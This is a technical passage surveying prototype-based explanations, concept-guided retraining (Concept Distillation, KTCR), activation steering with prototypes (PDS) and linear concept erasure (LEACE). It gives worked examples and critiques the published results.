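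Examples show why the model gave its answer if the decision rule is simple, the prototypes are real examples, and people can recognise the similarity. ProtoPNet's design ensures the first two. KMEx has a simple rule, but its prototypes are centroids, and the picture it displays for each is only the nearest neighbour. Neither design guarantees that people will recognise the similarity, because the encoder determines which activations are close.

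Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether the image parts that ProtoPNet matches also look similar to people. They added noise too faint for people to notice, which made the network match a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach while still naming the right species. The noise moved at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% of the pictures for one version of the network and 93% for another. Carefully designed noise causes errors in ordinary networks too, so this is evidence that the explanations can fail, not that they usually do. Hoffmann and colleagues also say that ProtoPNet usually gives understandable reasons.

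Their other experiment is more worrying because it needs no attacker. They applied JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces, to the training pictures of half the species. When the test pictures of those same species were also compressed, accuracy was 80% to 82%. On the uncompressed originals, it fell to between 45% and 50%. The networks relied on the traces, but the explanations still showed parts of birds and gave viewers no sign that compression mattered.

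Studies with ordinary users support this. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four explanation methods, including ProtoPNet and a decision tree of prototypes called ProtoTree, with nearly 1,000 people. Participants' judgments of similarity differed from the models'. Across the study, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they had to use the explanations to pick the correct prediction from four, they were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In a study with 15 people, *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* found that only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were fully useful for identifying the class.

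In response, supporters have tried to bring the two kinds of similarity closer together. Hoffmann and colleagues found that compressing training pictures at random restored accuracy on the originals to 76–78% and made the similarity scores more consistent. Training against the deceptive noise cut the noise's success rate to 34% and 27%, but also lowered accuracy on normal pictures by about 20 points. PIP-Net, a later design, trains the network to assign the same prototype to two altered versions of a patch. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) uses users' judgments of whether a prototype's patches show one thing or several, and splits the prototypes they find inconsistent.

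These remedies help with mismatches that someone has anticipated or noticed. Training with random compression, for example, teaches the network to ignore compression, but not other invisible differences between two collections of photographs. A 2025 review, *This looks like what?*, still describes the gap between human and model similarity as unresolved.

The objection that the encoder remains opaque is more fundamental than any single mismatch. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that if a person and a network find two patches similar for different reasons, the person would have to interpret the network's activations, which come from the same kind of convolutional layers that the prototypes were supposed to explain. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) show that a classifier that used pieces of car pictures as its prototypes still identified bird species with 85% accuracy, so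 good accuracy is not evidence that the prototypes mean anything to people.

A picture of the nearest prototype doesn't show which feature decided the class, as the earlier example of coloured digits illustrates. Suppose KMEx has prototypes for the digit "zero" at (5, 1) for thick red examples and (5, −1) for thin red ones, and prototypes for the digit "one" at (−5, 1) for thick green examples and (−5, −1) for thin green ones. A new thick red zero has the activation (5, 1), so the explanation displays another thick red zero. The squared distance is 0 to this prototype and 100 to the nearest prototype for "one", and the whole difference lies along the colour coordinate. But the two pictures share their shape, colour and thickness, and a viewer would probably attribute the decision to shape.

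The explanation reveals more when the model makes a mistake. A thick green 0 has the activation (−5, 1), and KMEx matches it to a thick green 1. The shapes differ but the colours agree, so the viewer has reason to suspect colour. An analyst can recolour digits to produce such cases and see which distances change. With a reliable CAV for colour, the analyst could also calculate how much of the difference between two squared distances lies along that vector, as in the example.

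Prototype classifiers make it easy to find which stored examples an answer depends on, leaving only a few distances to explain. They don't explain those distances, because the distances depend on everything the encoder has done. Ley and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in PRISM, which exposes only the model's final step, and suggest adding prototypes inside the earlier transformer layers. These could show how a decision develops, but each would still be compared with activations from the layers before it.

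## Retraining a model to ignore or use a concept

A researcher who finds that a digit classifier relies on colour can try to retrain it to ignore colour. Concept Distillation, the method for which Gupta and colleagues introduced their prototypes, does this by adding a penalty to ordinary training. Reversing the penalty makes a model rely more on a concept.

### The training loop

The method uses two networks. The student is the classifier that the researcher wants to correct, and the teacher is another network that supplies the concept direction. Gupta and colleagues use DINO as the teacher, in a version with 85 million parameters. The loop has five steps:

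1. Run k-means on the student's activations for each class at the chosen layer. The centroids are the class prototypes.
2. Run concept pictures and contrast pictures through both networks. Train a small autoencoder to translate the teacher's activations into the student's activation space. Its encoder has to reproduce the student's activation for the same picture, and its decoder has to recover the teacher's activation.
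3. Fit a logistic regression that separates the translated concept pictures from the translated contrast pictures. This gives the CAV.
4. Fine-tune the student on L = L_o + λL_C, where L_o is the ordinary classification loss and L_C is the absolute cosine between the gradient of the prototype loss and the CAV.
5. After a set number of steps, recompute the prototypes and move the old ones part of the way towards the new ones. Steps 2 and 3 can also be repeated.

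In the main experiments, Gupta and colleagues set λ to about 20 and kept the first CAV throughout, because recomputing it changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points. For the digits, retraining took less than two hours on one graphics card.

The concept loss acts only on the layers up to the chosen one, and the classification loss adjusts the rest. In ColorMNIST, colour predicts every training label, so the classification loss does not push the student to switch from colour to shape, and only the concept loss can.

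### Why the CAV comes from another network

Concept directions fitted in a biased student are unreliable because its training never required it to distinguish the concept from the class. If every red digit is a zero, the student can use the same activations for red and for zero. A CAV for red fitted in the student may then point partly towards "zero", and training against it would also suppress evidence for the shape of a zero.

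Gupta and colleagues' comparison of red patches with red zeros also included two other kinds of picture. The table shows the cosine similarity of each kind with a CAV for red:

| Pictures | DINO | DINO, translated | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red patches | 0.084 | 0.287 | −0.023 |
| Red zeros | −0.013 | −0.044 | −0.019 |
| Other digits in red | −0.009 | 0.014 | −0.013 |
| Zeros in other colours | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.000 |

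Red patches score highest with DINO's CAV, but zeros in other colours score higher than red zeros in all three columns. If a direction represented redness in digits, red zeros should score higher. The test therefore supports using DINO to recognise red patches, but not the claim that its CAV captures the colour of a digit.

A second experiment is more informative. Gupta and colleagues replaced DINO with small teachers of the student's own design, trained on digits with varying degrees of colour bias:

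| Teacher | Student's accuracy with reversed colours |
|---|---|
| None (CAV from the student) | 26.97% |
| Small, 5% of training digits biased | 40.47% |
| Small, 10% biased | 33.18% |
| Small, 25% biased | 30.38% |
| Small, 75% biased | 28.74% |
| Small, 90% biased | 23.23% |
| Small, 100% biased | 23.63% |
| Small, trained on grey digits | 23.6% |
| DINO | 41.83% |

The least biased small teacher did almost as well as DINO, so the teacher's size seems to matter less than whether it has seen colours that are unrelated to the digits. However, anyone who has digits with unrelated colours could train the classifier on them directly. DINO's advantage is that it needs no new digits. Teachers with 90% or 100% bias did slightly worse than no teacher, perhaps because translation adds error.

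A good teacher can't correct for flaws in the concept pictures. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show how easily a probe trained on photographs learns something other than the intended concept. They trained a probe to detect a concept such as "horse" and collected pictures without horses that it misclassified as horses. They then trained a second probe to recognise these pictures. The second probes were trained without any pictures of the real concept, but they still detected it with 74% accuracy on average over 148 concepts, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The average cosine similarity between the two kinds of CAV was 0.62.

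A typical direction learned without any examples of the concept would therefore pass Gupta and colleagues' 70% accuracy filter. Their flat patches contain fewer accidental cues than photographs, but they differ from the white shapes in the contrast pictures both in colour and in filling the whole picture.

### Results on the biased digits

Besides ColorMNIST, Gupta and colleagues used two other sets of biased digits. In TextureMNIST, which they created, each class has a texture instead of a colour during training, and the test digits have random textures. DecoyMNIST adds a grey corner patch that indicates the class.

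The rival methods penalise explanations rather than concept directions. CDEP, from *Interpretations are useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019), penalises the contribution of chosen pixels to the prediction. On ColorMNIST, it discourages the network from using single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. RRR and EG penalise gradients with respect to the pixels. The last column of the table is for Concept Distillation with RRR's penalty added.

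| Dataset | Untreated | CDEP | RRR | EG | Student's CAV | DINO's CAV | DINO's CAV and RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | 0.1% | 31.0% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 26.97% | 41.83% | 50.93% |
| DecoyMNIST | 52.84% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 87.49% | 98.58% | 98.98% |
| TextureMNIST | 11.23% | 10.18% | 11.35% | 10.43% | 38.72% | 48.82% | 56.57% |

Guessing gets about 10% of digits right, and a good classifier gets more than 99% of ordinary digits right. Concept Distillation therefore improves accuracy on ColorMNIST a great deal but does not come close to solving it. Rieger and colleagues call ColorMNIST a toy example that anyone could solve by reducing the pictures to one colour channel. On DecoyMNIST, all the methods work, and the simpler RRR does as well as Concept Distillation.

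The comparison on TextureMNIST is less fair. The competing methods kept the rule against single pixels, which makes little sense for textures because they are patterns across many pixels. The untreated network scored 11.35% on all four test sets that Gupta and colleagues tried. That is the share of ones among the standard MNIST test digits, so the network was probably predicting "one" every time. CDEP scored 10.18% on all four, which also suggests that training had failed.

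Other test sets show that the ColorMNIST student still depended on colour. With the extra RRR penalty, it scored 50.93% on reversed colours, 46.62% on random colours, 38.88% when every pixel had its own random colour and 32.30% on random textures. A network that used only shape would score about the same on reversed and random colours, and much higher on both. But the student beat CDEP on every test set, by 4 to 28 points.

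### What the prototypes add

Gupta and colleagues' summary of their components lists 30.94% for the teacher alone and 50.93% for the teacher with prototypes. The 50.93% is the score with the extra RRR penalty, so the 20-point difference isn't due to prototypes alone. Their other comparisons separate the effects:

| Gradient used in the concept loss | Student's CAV | DINO's CAV |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | not reported | 25.55% |
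| Output loss | 9.96% | 30.94% |
| Prototype loss, fixed prototypes | not reported | 40.02% |
| Prototype loss, updated prototypes | 26.97% | 41.83% |

With DINO's CAV, prototypes add 9 to 11 points over the output loss, and the RRR penalty adds another 9. With the student's own CAV, prototypes add 17 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation for gains this large, though it could explain the small gain from updating the prototypes. Gupta and colleagues chose seven clusters and 150 concept pictures because these gave the highest accuracy on ColorMNIST. If they used the test pictures to choose, that would inflate the result.

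Gupta and colleagues also report lower TCAV scores after retraining as evidence of lower sensitivity:

| | Age (BFFHQ) | Colour (ColorMNIST) | Textures (TextureMNIST) | Patches (DecoyMNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| After retraining | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

A lower TCAV score isn't necessarily better, because the neutral value is 0.5. The score for textures moved towards 0.5, but the scores for colour and age ended up further from it. By this measure, colour went from having no consistent effect to counting against the correct class in most pictures.

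As with the microscope artefact and melanoma, TCAV can also mislead when a concept and a class occur together. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, describe an example in which vertical lines are red and horizontal lines are green. The TCAV score for colour can be high even if the model uses only the orientation. As a remedy, they describe a measure by Goyal and colleagues that changes the concept in the picture and compares the average outputs:

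E[f(x | do(c = 1))] − E[f(x | do(c = 0))].

Testing digits with reversed colours follows the same idea, so the accuracies are much better evidence than the TCAV scores.

### Faces and shading

The results on BFFHQ are hard to interpret because Gupta and colleagues describe the task as recognising gender when age is the misleading cue, but they took the data split from *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which uses it for the reverse task of recognising age when gender is the misleading cue. In the 2021 version, 0.5% of the training faces are exceptions to the pattern of young women and old men, and the test set contains only exceptions.

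Concept Distillation scored 63%, with a spread of 0.79. Gupta and colleagues compare this with 56.87% for an untreated network and 61.27% for DFA, Lee and colleagues' method. Both comparison figures match Lee and colleagues' results for age, so if the student learned gender, the comparison is between two different tasks. The 61.27% also comes from an incomplete version of DFA, and the full method scored 63.87%. Even if the tasks are the same, Concept Distillation therefore does only about as well as full DFA.

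Gupta and colleagues also used the concept loss on a task without classes, in which a model separates a photograph into the colour of its surfaces and the light that falls on them. The mean squared error for surface colour fell from 0.066 to 0.052, while extra training without the concept loss raised it to 0.080. Errors for the lighting barely changed. They applied the loss at the last layer, so no prototypes were involved, and the results are evidence only for training with concept directions in general.

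### Why does it work when colour never varies within a class?

In the earlier calculation with red and green digits, L_C was zero for a concept that all members of a class share equally. ColorMNIST colors every digit 0 the same red, so the concept loss should have almost no effect. Yet accuracy rises by more than 40 points. Gupta and colleagues don't discuss this, so the explanations here are conjectures.

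Colour activation may vary with the amount of ink. Suppose a thin zero has the activation (4, −1) and a thick one (6, 1), where the first number is for red and the second for thickness. The class centre is (5, 0), and L_C for colour is 0.71. If retraining halves the layer's response to colour, the activations become (2, −1) and (3, 1), and L_C falls to 0.45 once the prototypes are updated. This also halves the distance between the two classes, red zeros and green ones, so penalising variation within classes would weaken the colour shortcut.

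This explanation is hard to reconcile with the result for fixed prototypes. If the centre stays at (5, 0), the new activations lie far from it along the colour direction, and L_C rises to 0.92. Fixed prototypes should therefore work against weakening the layer's response to colour, but they improved results almost as much as updated ones did.

The network could also reduce L_C without changing its response to colour. The cosine depends on how large the colour activations are relative to the others, so doubling the thickness activations also lowers L_C from 0.71 to 0.45, with either kind of prototype. This might give the later layers more detail about strokes, although they would not necessarily use it.

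A third possibility is that a strong penalty disrupts what the student has learned in a less specific way. The first 10 points of improvement don't require the student to use shape, because a network that stops associating colours with digits will be right 10% of the time by chance. Even the CAV from the teacher trained only on grey digits, which had learned nothing about colour, raised the student's accuracy to 23.6%, a gain more than half as large as DINO's. But the direction clearly matters too, because the less biased teachers did better.

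Two experiments would help decide between these explanations. Researchers could dim the thick digits so that every digit in a class contains the same total amount of colour. If the variation in ink explains the improvement, most of the improvement should disappear. They could also repeat the training with the same λ but with random directions in place of the CAV, to measure the non-specific effect. In both experiments, they should measure the distance between the class means along a reliable colour direction before and after retraining.

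### KTCR: making a language model more sensitive

Garg, Kavuri and colleagues (2024), in *KTCR*, adapted the method to make a classifier more sensitive to implicit hate speech, such as posts that blame a nationality for a virus without using a slur. The student is RoBERTa-Base, a language model they had trained on toxic comments from Wikipedia. The teacher is the larger RoBERTa-Large, trained on implicitly hateful posts about East Asia. They used two clusters per class and a weight of 5 for the concept loss.

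The student's F1 on the East Asian dataset rose from 0.27 to 0.61, although its own training data contained no such posts. But the 3,000 posts that trained the teacher also served as concept examples, so the student did learn from them indirectly. The AUC, which is the probability that a hateful post gets a higher score than a harmless one, rose only from 0.64 to 0.68. The student therefore became only slightly better at ranking posts, and much of the gain in F1 may come from a general rise in its scores. Lowering the original classifier's threshold might have produced a similar gain and would have been a useful baseline.

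When Garg and colleagues added implicitly hateful posts to the student's training data, the configuration with the best F1 had an F1 of 0.72 and an AUC of 0.81, and the one with the best AUC had an F1 of 0.69 and an AUC of 0.91. An earlier method that only adds 3,000 well-chosen posts to the training data had an F1 of 0.61 and an AUC of 0.81. For 3,000 posts each for teacher and student, the paper gives the F1 as 0.72 in one place and 0.61 in another.

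Detection of the new kind of hate improved, but detection of the old kind got worse in students trained with the added posts. Their F1 on the Wikipedia comments fell from 0.82 to 0.76 or 0.77, while F1 for students trained without those posts rose to 0.89.

Garg and colleagues also describe the loss incorrectly. They write that L_C is smallest when the gradient aligns with the CAV, but L_C is an absolute cosine, so it reaches its maximum of 1 there. They correctly say that minimising 1 − L_C increases sensitivity, yet their printed algorithm minimises L_o + γL_C, where γ is the weight of the concept loss, which would make the model less sensitive to implicit hate. If the code follows the algorithm, the improvement must have some other cause. They also didn't run the method without prototypes, so we can't tell from their results what prototypes contribute to a language model.

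### How far to trust the method

The evidence that prototypes help comes mainly from one layer of one small network and one dataset with an artificial bias. No one appears to have independently replicated the image results.

A few counterexamples may be more useful than a concept loss. In Lee and colleagues' own set of coloured digits, an untreated network was 35% accurate on unbiased test digits when 0.5% of the training digits had unusual colours, and 82% accurate when 5% did. DFA, which trains separate encoders for the useful and misleading features and then swaps the misleading ones between pictures to create new combinations, raised the 35% to 65%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Concept Distillation, whose test reverses every colour, but they suggest that counterexamples are worth finding. Concept Distillation is most attractive when a researcher can collect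 pictures of the concept but not of the missing combinations.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the concept loss can also introduce a bias. Someone could make a classifier depend on gender or skin colour by minimising 1 − L_C for that concept. The same could happen by accident if the CAV mixes the intended concept with another one, so a researcher should test the retrained model on groups that the concept examples might not distinguish.

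### Later ways of correcting models

More recent methods often specify which parts of a picture the model should use. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, do this for vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. A language model proposes concepts for each class, such as "long beak" for a bird, and a second model marks where they appear. The researchers then compute a relevance map Φ with a version of LRP and retrain the model to reduce

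−(1/|S|) Σ_{p in S} log Φ_p and −(1/|S̄|) Σ_{p not in S} log(1 − Φ_p),

where S contains the marked positions and S̄ the rest. The first term rewards relevance inside the marked area and the second penalises it outside. A further term keeps the model's predictions close to its original ones, because accuracy drops sharply without it.

Elisha and colleagues used only 1,500 training pictures, three for each of 500 ImageNet classes. They report better accuracy on five collections of unusual pictures, including sketches and objects seen from odd angles, and on classes left out of the retraining. This test is broader than the one on coloured digits and uses larger models. The method needs neither a CAV nor prototypes, but it can correct a model only when the model relies on the wrong part of a picture. A red zero's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so no mask could separate them, although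 a concept direction could in principle.

Other methods start from examples of the mistake. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) deals with models that infer an object's presence from its usual background. The method divides the data into examples whose answers the model should keep and examples whose misleading answers it should unlearn. Training only to make the misleading answers less likely can damage the model, so two of the three training objectives compare the new model with the original. Like DFA, the method relies on finding pictures in which the object and its background don't occur together.

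Some researchers use the concept direction without a training loop. *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector* (2025) uses pairs of inputs to a video generator that differ only in an unsafe concept. It averages the differences between their activations to get the simple kind of CAV, then calculates a change to the weights directly from it. Using matched pairs avoids much of the confusion between concepts that occurs in CAVs from unmatched pictures. Where pairs aren't available, a partial alternative is to fine-tune the CAVs themselves, as *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) does, so that those for correlated concepts point in more distinct directions.

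A model can also be made to ignore a concept without changing its weights. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) corrects a bird classifier that relies on backgrounds of land or water. It finds the features that the model uses for each class, keeps those that both classes share and replaces the others with their average values while the model runs. On the hardest group, waterbirds photographed on land, the paper reports the best accuracy of the methods it compares. But this rule could also remove good evidence that appears in only one class, such as a waterbird's webbed feet.

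## Steering a running model with prototypes

Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. It doesn't change the weights, so an operator can turn it on for one conversation and off for the next, which fine-tuning doesn't allow. The simplest method needs only two class prototypes: the mean activation for inputs that have some property and the mean for inputs that lack it.

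### Adding the difference between two means

Suppose a layer produces two numbers, and its mean activation is (4, 3) for polite replies and (1, 2) for rude ones. Subtracting the rude mean from the polite mean gives the steering vector (3, 1). To steer the model, a researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the activation,

f′ = f + m(μ_pos − μ_neg),

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. With a strength m of 0.5, the activation (1, 1) becomes (2.5, 1.5). If the later layers compute the logit for "please" as twice the first number minus the second, this raises it from 1 to 3.5.

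The steering vector differs only in length from the simple CAV that Wenkmann and Garreau describe. Steering adds the same vector for every input, whether or not a change is needed. At a strength of 1, this moves a typical rude reply exactly to the polite mean, but it moves a typical polite reply to (7, 4), well beyond that mean.

The method is called contrastive activation addition when the two sets of examples differ mainly in the property of interest. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) used it to give language models personality traits such as narcissism. They asked a model whether it would say each of a set of statements and recorded its last-token activations for the answers "Yes" and "No". The narcissistic answer was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so the vector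 could not just represent the word "Yes".

### Why adding a vector works

Bigelow and colleagues explain steering as a change in what the model believes before it sees any evidence. They assume that the later layers read a concept from the activation as a logistic classifier would, with log odds of w · f + b. Adding m times a vector d then changes the log odds by m(w · d), which is the same for every input. Examples of the behaviour in the prompt also raise the log odds, but by less and less as they accumulate. With N examples, the total is

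log odds = am + b + γN^(1−α),

where b is the starting value, a is the effect of the vector, and γ and α describe how fast the evidence accumulates.

With b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model without steering needs 16 examples in the prompt to have a 50% chance of showing the trait. At a steering strength of 1, it needs only 4. With 4 examples, the probability of the trait is 0.12 without steering, 0.50 at strength 1 and 0.88 at strength 2. A small change in strength can therefore change behaviour abruptly, even though the log odds rise steadily.

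Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B, using five traits and up to 128 examples in the prompt, and found that it fits well. At steering strengths they had left out of the fit, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The test was fairly easy, because most of these strengths lay between ones used in the fit, and the formula predicted averages over 100 prompts rather than single answers. For traits that the model already tends to claim, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87.

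These results support the assumption of a logistic readout, at least for yes-or-no answers and moderate strengths. They don't establish that the model has beliefs in any richer sense. The method had no clear effect on some models, including Phi-4-mini, and in the others it worked at only one or a few layers, such as layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B.

### When the difference is zero

A single steering vector fails if the positive examples lie on opposite sides of the negative ones. Suppose the property is "holds an extreme opinion" and the first coordinate runs from strong disapproval to strong approval. Half the positive examples might then centre on (−2, 0) and half on (2, 0), with the negative examples centred on (0, 0). Both means are (0, 0), so the steering vector, which is the difference between them, is zero and has no effect at any strength.

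K-means with two clusters would find both groups of positive examples. Subtracting the negative mean from each centroid gives two steering vectors, (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Adding both would again have no effect, so the researcher needs a rule that depends on the input, such as using the vector for the nearest centroid. An activation of (0.5, 1) would then move to (2.5, 1), and (−0.5, 1) would move to (−2.5, 1).

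### Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering

Kayan and Zhang (2025), in *Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering for Large Language Models*, use several prototypes to make a language model reason better. They call the method PDS, and it has four steps:

1. Write each training problem as two prompts, one of which adds "Let's think step by step". Record the last token's activation for both and subtract the neutral one from the other.
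2. Run k-means on these differences. The centroids μ_1, …, μ_K are the prototypes. Choose K by looking for the point where extra clusters stop reducing the total squared distance by much.
3. For a new problem with activation h, project h onto every prototype and add up the results: v(h) = Σ_j (h · μ_j / ‖μ_j‖²) μ_j.
4. Replace h with h + m v(h) when the model produces its first output token, and let it write the rest without steering.

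The prototypes here are average changes in activation, so they summarise what an instruction does to the model rather than what a class of inputs looks like.

The rule works in the example with opposite groups, where a mean difference fails. The projections of (0.5, 1) onto (2, 0) and (−2, 0) are both (0.5, 0). Their sum is (1, 0), so at a strength of 1 the activation moves to (1.5, 1). Similarly, an activation of (−0.5, 1) moves to (−1.5, 1).

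PDS amplifies whatever an activation already has along the lines through the prototypes, even if it points away from step-by-step reasoning. This happens because a projection depends only on the line through a prototype, so it is the same for the prototype and its opposite. This is a drawback when the direction matters. With a single prototype at (2, 0), for example, PDS moves the activation (−1, 1) to (−2, 1), further from the prototype. Adding the prototype itself would have moved it closer, to (1, 1).

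Kayan and Zhang's prototypes were only 8 to 22 degrees apart, so they did not cancel each other and a mean difference would have worked. Because they point in nearly the same direction, PDS mostly enlarges the activation's component in that direction. With the nine prototypes for one dataset, a strength of 1 makes that component roughly ten times as large.

Kayan and Zhang describe mean-difference steering as a special case of PDS, but PDS with one prototype still projects the activation instead of adding a fixed vector. Their comparison therefore changes both the number of prototypes and how they are applied. Also testing projection onto the single mean difference would have separated the two effects.

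They tested Llama-3-Instruct-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, gave no instruction or demanded an immediate answer. The table shows accuracy:

| Dataset and prompt | No steering | Mean difference | PDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, step by step | 71% | 75% | 78% |
| GSM8K, no instruction | 68% | 74% | 78% |
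| GSM8K, immediate answer | 11% | 18% | 21% |
| AQuA-RAT, step by step | 49% | 50% | 53% |
| AQuA-RAT, no instruction | 46% | 50% | 53% |
| AQuA-RAT, immediate answer | 29% | 30% | 31% |

On GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, the gains over the mean difference are somewhat larger than chance would usually produce. AQuA-RAT has only 254 problems, so a lead of 3 points is about eight problems and could easily be chance.

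The most interesting result is the rise in accuracy from 11% to 21% when the model had to answer immediately. Its answers still averaged six or seven tokens, so it wasn't writing out extra steps. Kayan and Zhang conclude that PDS strengthens hidden reasoning. They say they always used a strength of 1, but their table of settings lists 10 for immediate answers on both datasets and 7 for AQuA-RAT without an instruction. If they chose those values by looking at test accuracy, the reported gains are too high.

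Results on five tasks from BIG-Bench, a broad collection of tests, were mixed. With the 8B model, PDS beat the mean difference in five of the fifteen combinations of task and prompt, lost in five and tied in five. With Llama-3-Instruct-70B, it won ten, lost one and tied four, partly because the mean difference often made the larger model worse. Compared with no steering, PDS improved five of the larger model's results, worsened three and left seven unchanged. Its largest gain, 6.2 points on physics questions, came from one more correct answer out of 16.

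Kayan and Zhang rescaled all the prototypes to length one to test whether prototypes scale the activation or direct it. Performance stayed the same, which they took as evidence that direction matters. But this result was guaranteed, because a prototype's length cancels out of the projection formula.

They also asked GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to name each cluster from 50 of its problems, without telling them where the clusters came from. The names agreed well for one GSM8K cluster ("Financial Arithmetic Problems", "Cost Analysis" and "Rate, Cost, and Profit") but not for another ("Ratio and Comparative Age Problems", "Fraction and Percentage Problems" and "Logical Deduction Puzzles"). The four BIG-Bench clusters matched four of the tasks: rhymes, geometry, chess and schedules.

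These names describe topics, but Kayan and Zhang interpret the clusters as reasoning strategies. Two problems about prices may need different methods, and one of them may need the same method as a problem about ages. Naming random groups of 50 problems would have shown how much agreement to expect without clustering.

### Removing a feature

A researcher can also steer a model by removing a feature. Subtracting a fixed vector is risky because it also changes the activations of inputs that never had the feature. Suppose a watermark raises an activation's first coordinate from about 1 to about 5. Subtracting (4, 0) changes a watermarked input's activation from (5, 3) to (1, 3), but it also changes a clean input's activation from (1, 3) to (−3, 3).

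A safer method sets the component along the watermark's direction to its usual value in clean pictures. If v is a unit vector in that direction and μ is the mean of the clean activations, the new activation is

f − ((f − μ) · v) v.

Both (5, 3) and (1, 3) then become (1, 3). *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses this kind of suppression in a method called P-ClArC (ClArC stands for Class Artifact Compensation). The method takes artefacts that an extended version of SpRAy has found, such as those in the ImageNet classifier VGG-16, and stops the network from using them in its predictions. It can only remove artefacts that someone has recognised.

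### When a linear probe can no longer find a concept

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact condition for removing a concept from the reach of linear probes, and the condition is about class means. Let X be the activation and Z the class label, with every class having a non-zero probability. The theorem is that no linear predictor WX + b can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, if and only if

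E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every class i.

In other words, all the class means must coincide.

One direction of the proof uses the convexity of the loss, which makes the average loss over a class at least as large as the loss at the class mean. If all the classes have the same mean, the predictor gives the same output at each mean, so it can't do better than a constant guess. For the other direction, suppose that two class means differ and the predictor starts from the best constant guess, with W = 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to W is then not zero, so a small step against the gradient reduces the loss.

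The method, also called LEACE, makes the means coincide while changing the activations as little as possible on average. It first rescales them to have equal variance in every direction, then removes the directions that correlate with the label, and finally reverses the rescaling. For two classes, this simplifies to

f′ = f − (w · (f − μ) / w · δ) δ,

where μ is the overall mean, δ the difference between the class means, and w = Σ⁻¹δ, with Σ the covariance matrix. LEACE thus measures the concept along a direction suited to a linear probe, but moves the activation along the mean difference. In the earlier example of Mahalanobis distance, the class means were (0, 0) and (2, 1) and the probe's weights were (0.5, 4). If the classes are equally common, LEACE moves both means to (1, 0.5) and the point (2, 0) to (2.6, 0.3).

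*LEACE* tests the method on short biographies that the language model BERT had turned into vectors. After the method removed gender from the vectors, linear classifiers could do no better than guess a person's gender, while accuracy at predicting their profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 with a new profession classifier trained on the altered vectors.

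The method also makes amnesic probing cleaner. To hide part-of-speech information from linear probes in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while repeated deletion removed 360 and still left some of the information. Removing this information did the most damage at layer 11, although probes usually read it best from earlier layers, a mismatch also seen in other cases.

Applying LEACE at every layer shows why such damage is hard to interpret. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no effect. In Pythia 6.9B, it raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 that a model would score if it ignored context and used only word frequencies. Such a model has no grammar at all, so some of the increase in Pythia's loss must reflect general disruption.

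### What equal means leave behind

The theorem doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, and it concerns convex losses rather than accuracy. In the example with opposite groups, the positive and negative means are both (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing, and a logistic regression would learn to give every input the same probability. But a nonlinear classifier that checks whether the first coordinate is far from zero would make no mistakes. Even a linear threshold at 1 would be right 75% of the time if the two classes are equally common.

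*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two limits of LEACE. The method makes the means coincide exactly only in the data used to fit it, and a concept can remain readable within each class of another label. The paper studies chest X-rays, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to hide is a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition.

Suppose 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of those without a tube. If a layer's average value is 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest, and tubes make no further difference, the averages are 0.8 with a tube and 0.2 without. LEACE has to close this gap, so it must either erase the linear evidence for the diagnosis or make patients with the same diagnosis differ by whether they have a tube. This conflict arises whenever the two labels are associated, as He and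 colleagues prove. In their experiments, tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis after LEACE.

### Mean differences, learned features and prompts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts in two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For detection, they scored how well each method separated texts with the concept from texts without it, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, a language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

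| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

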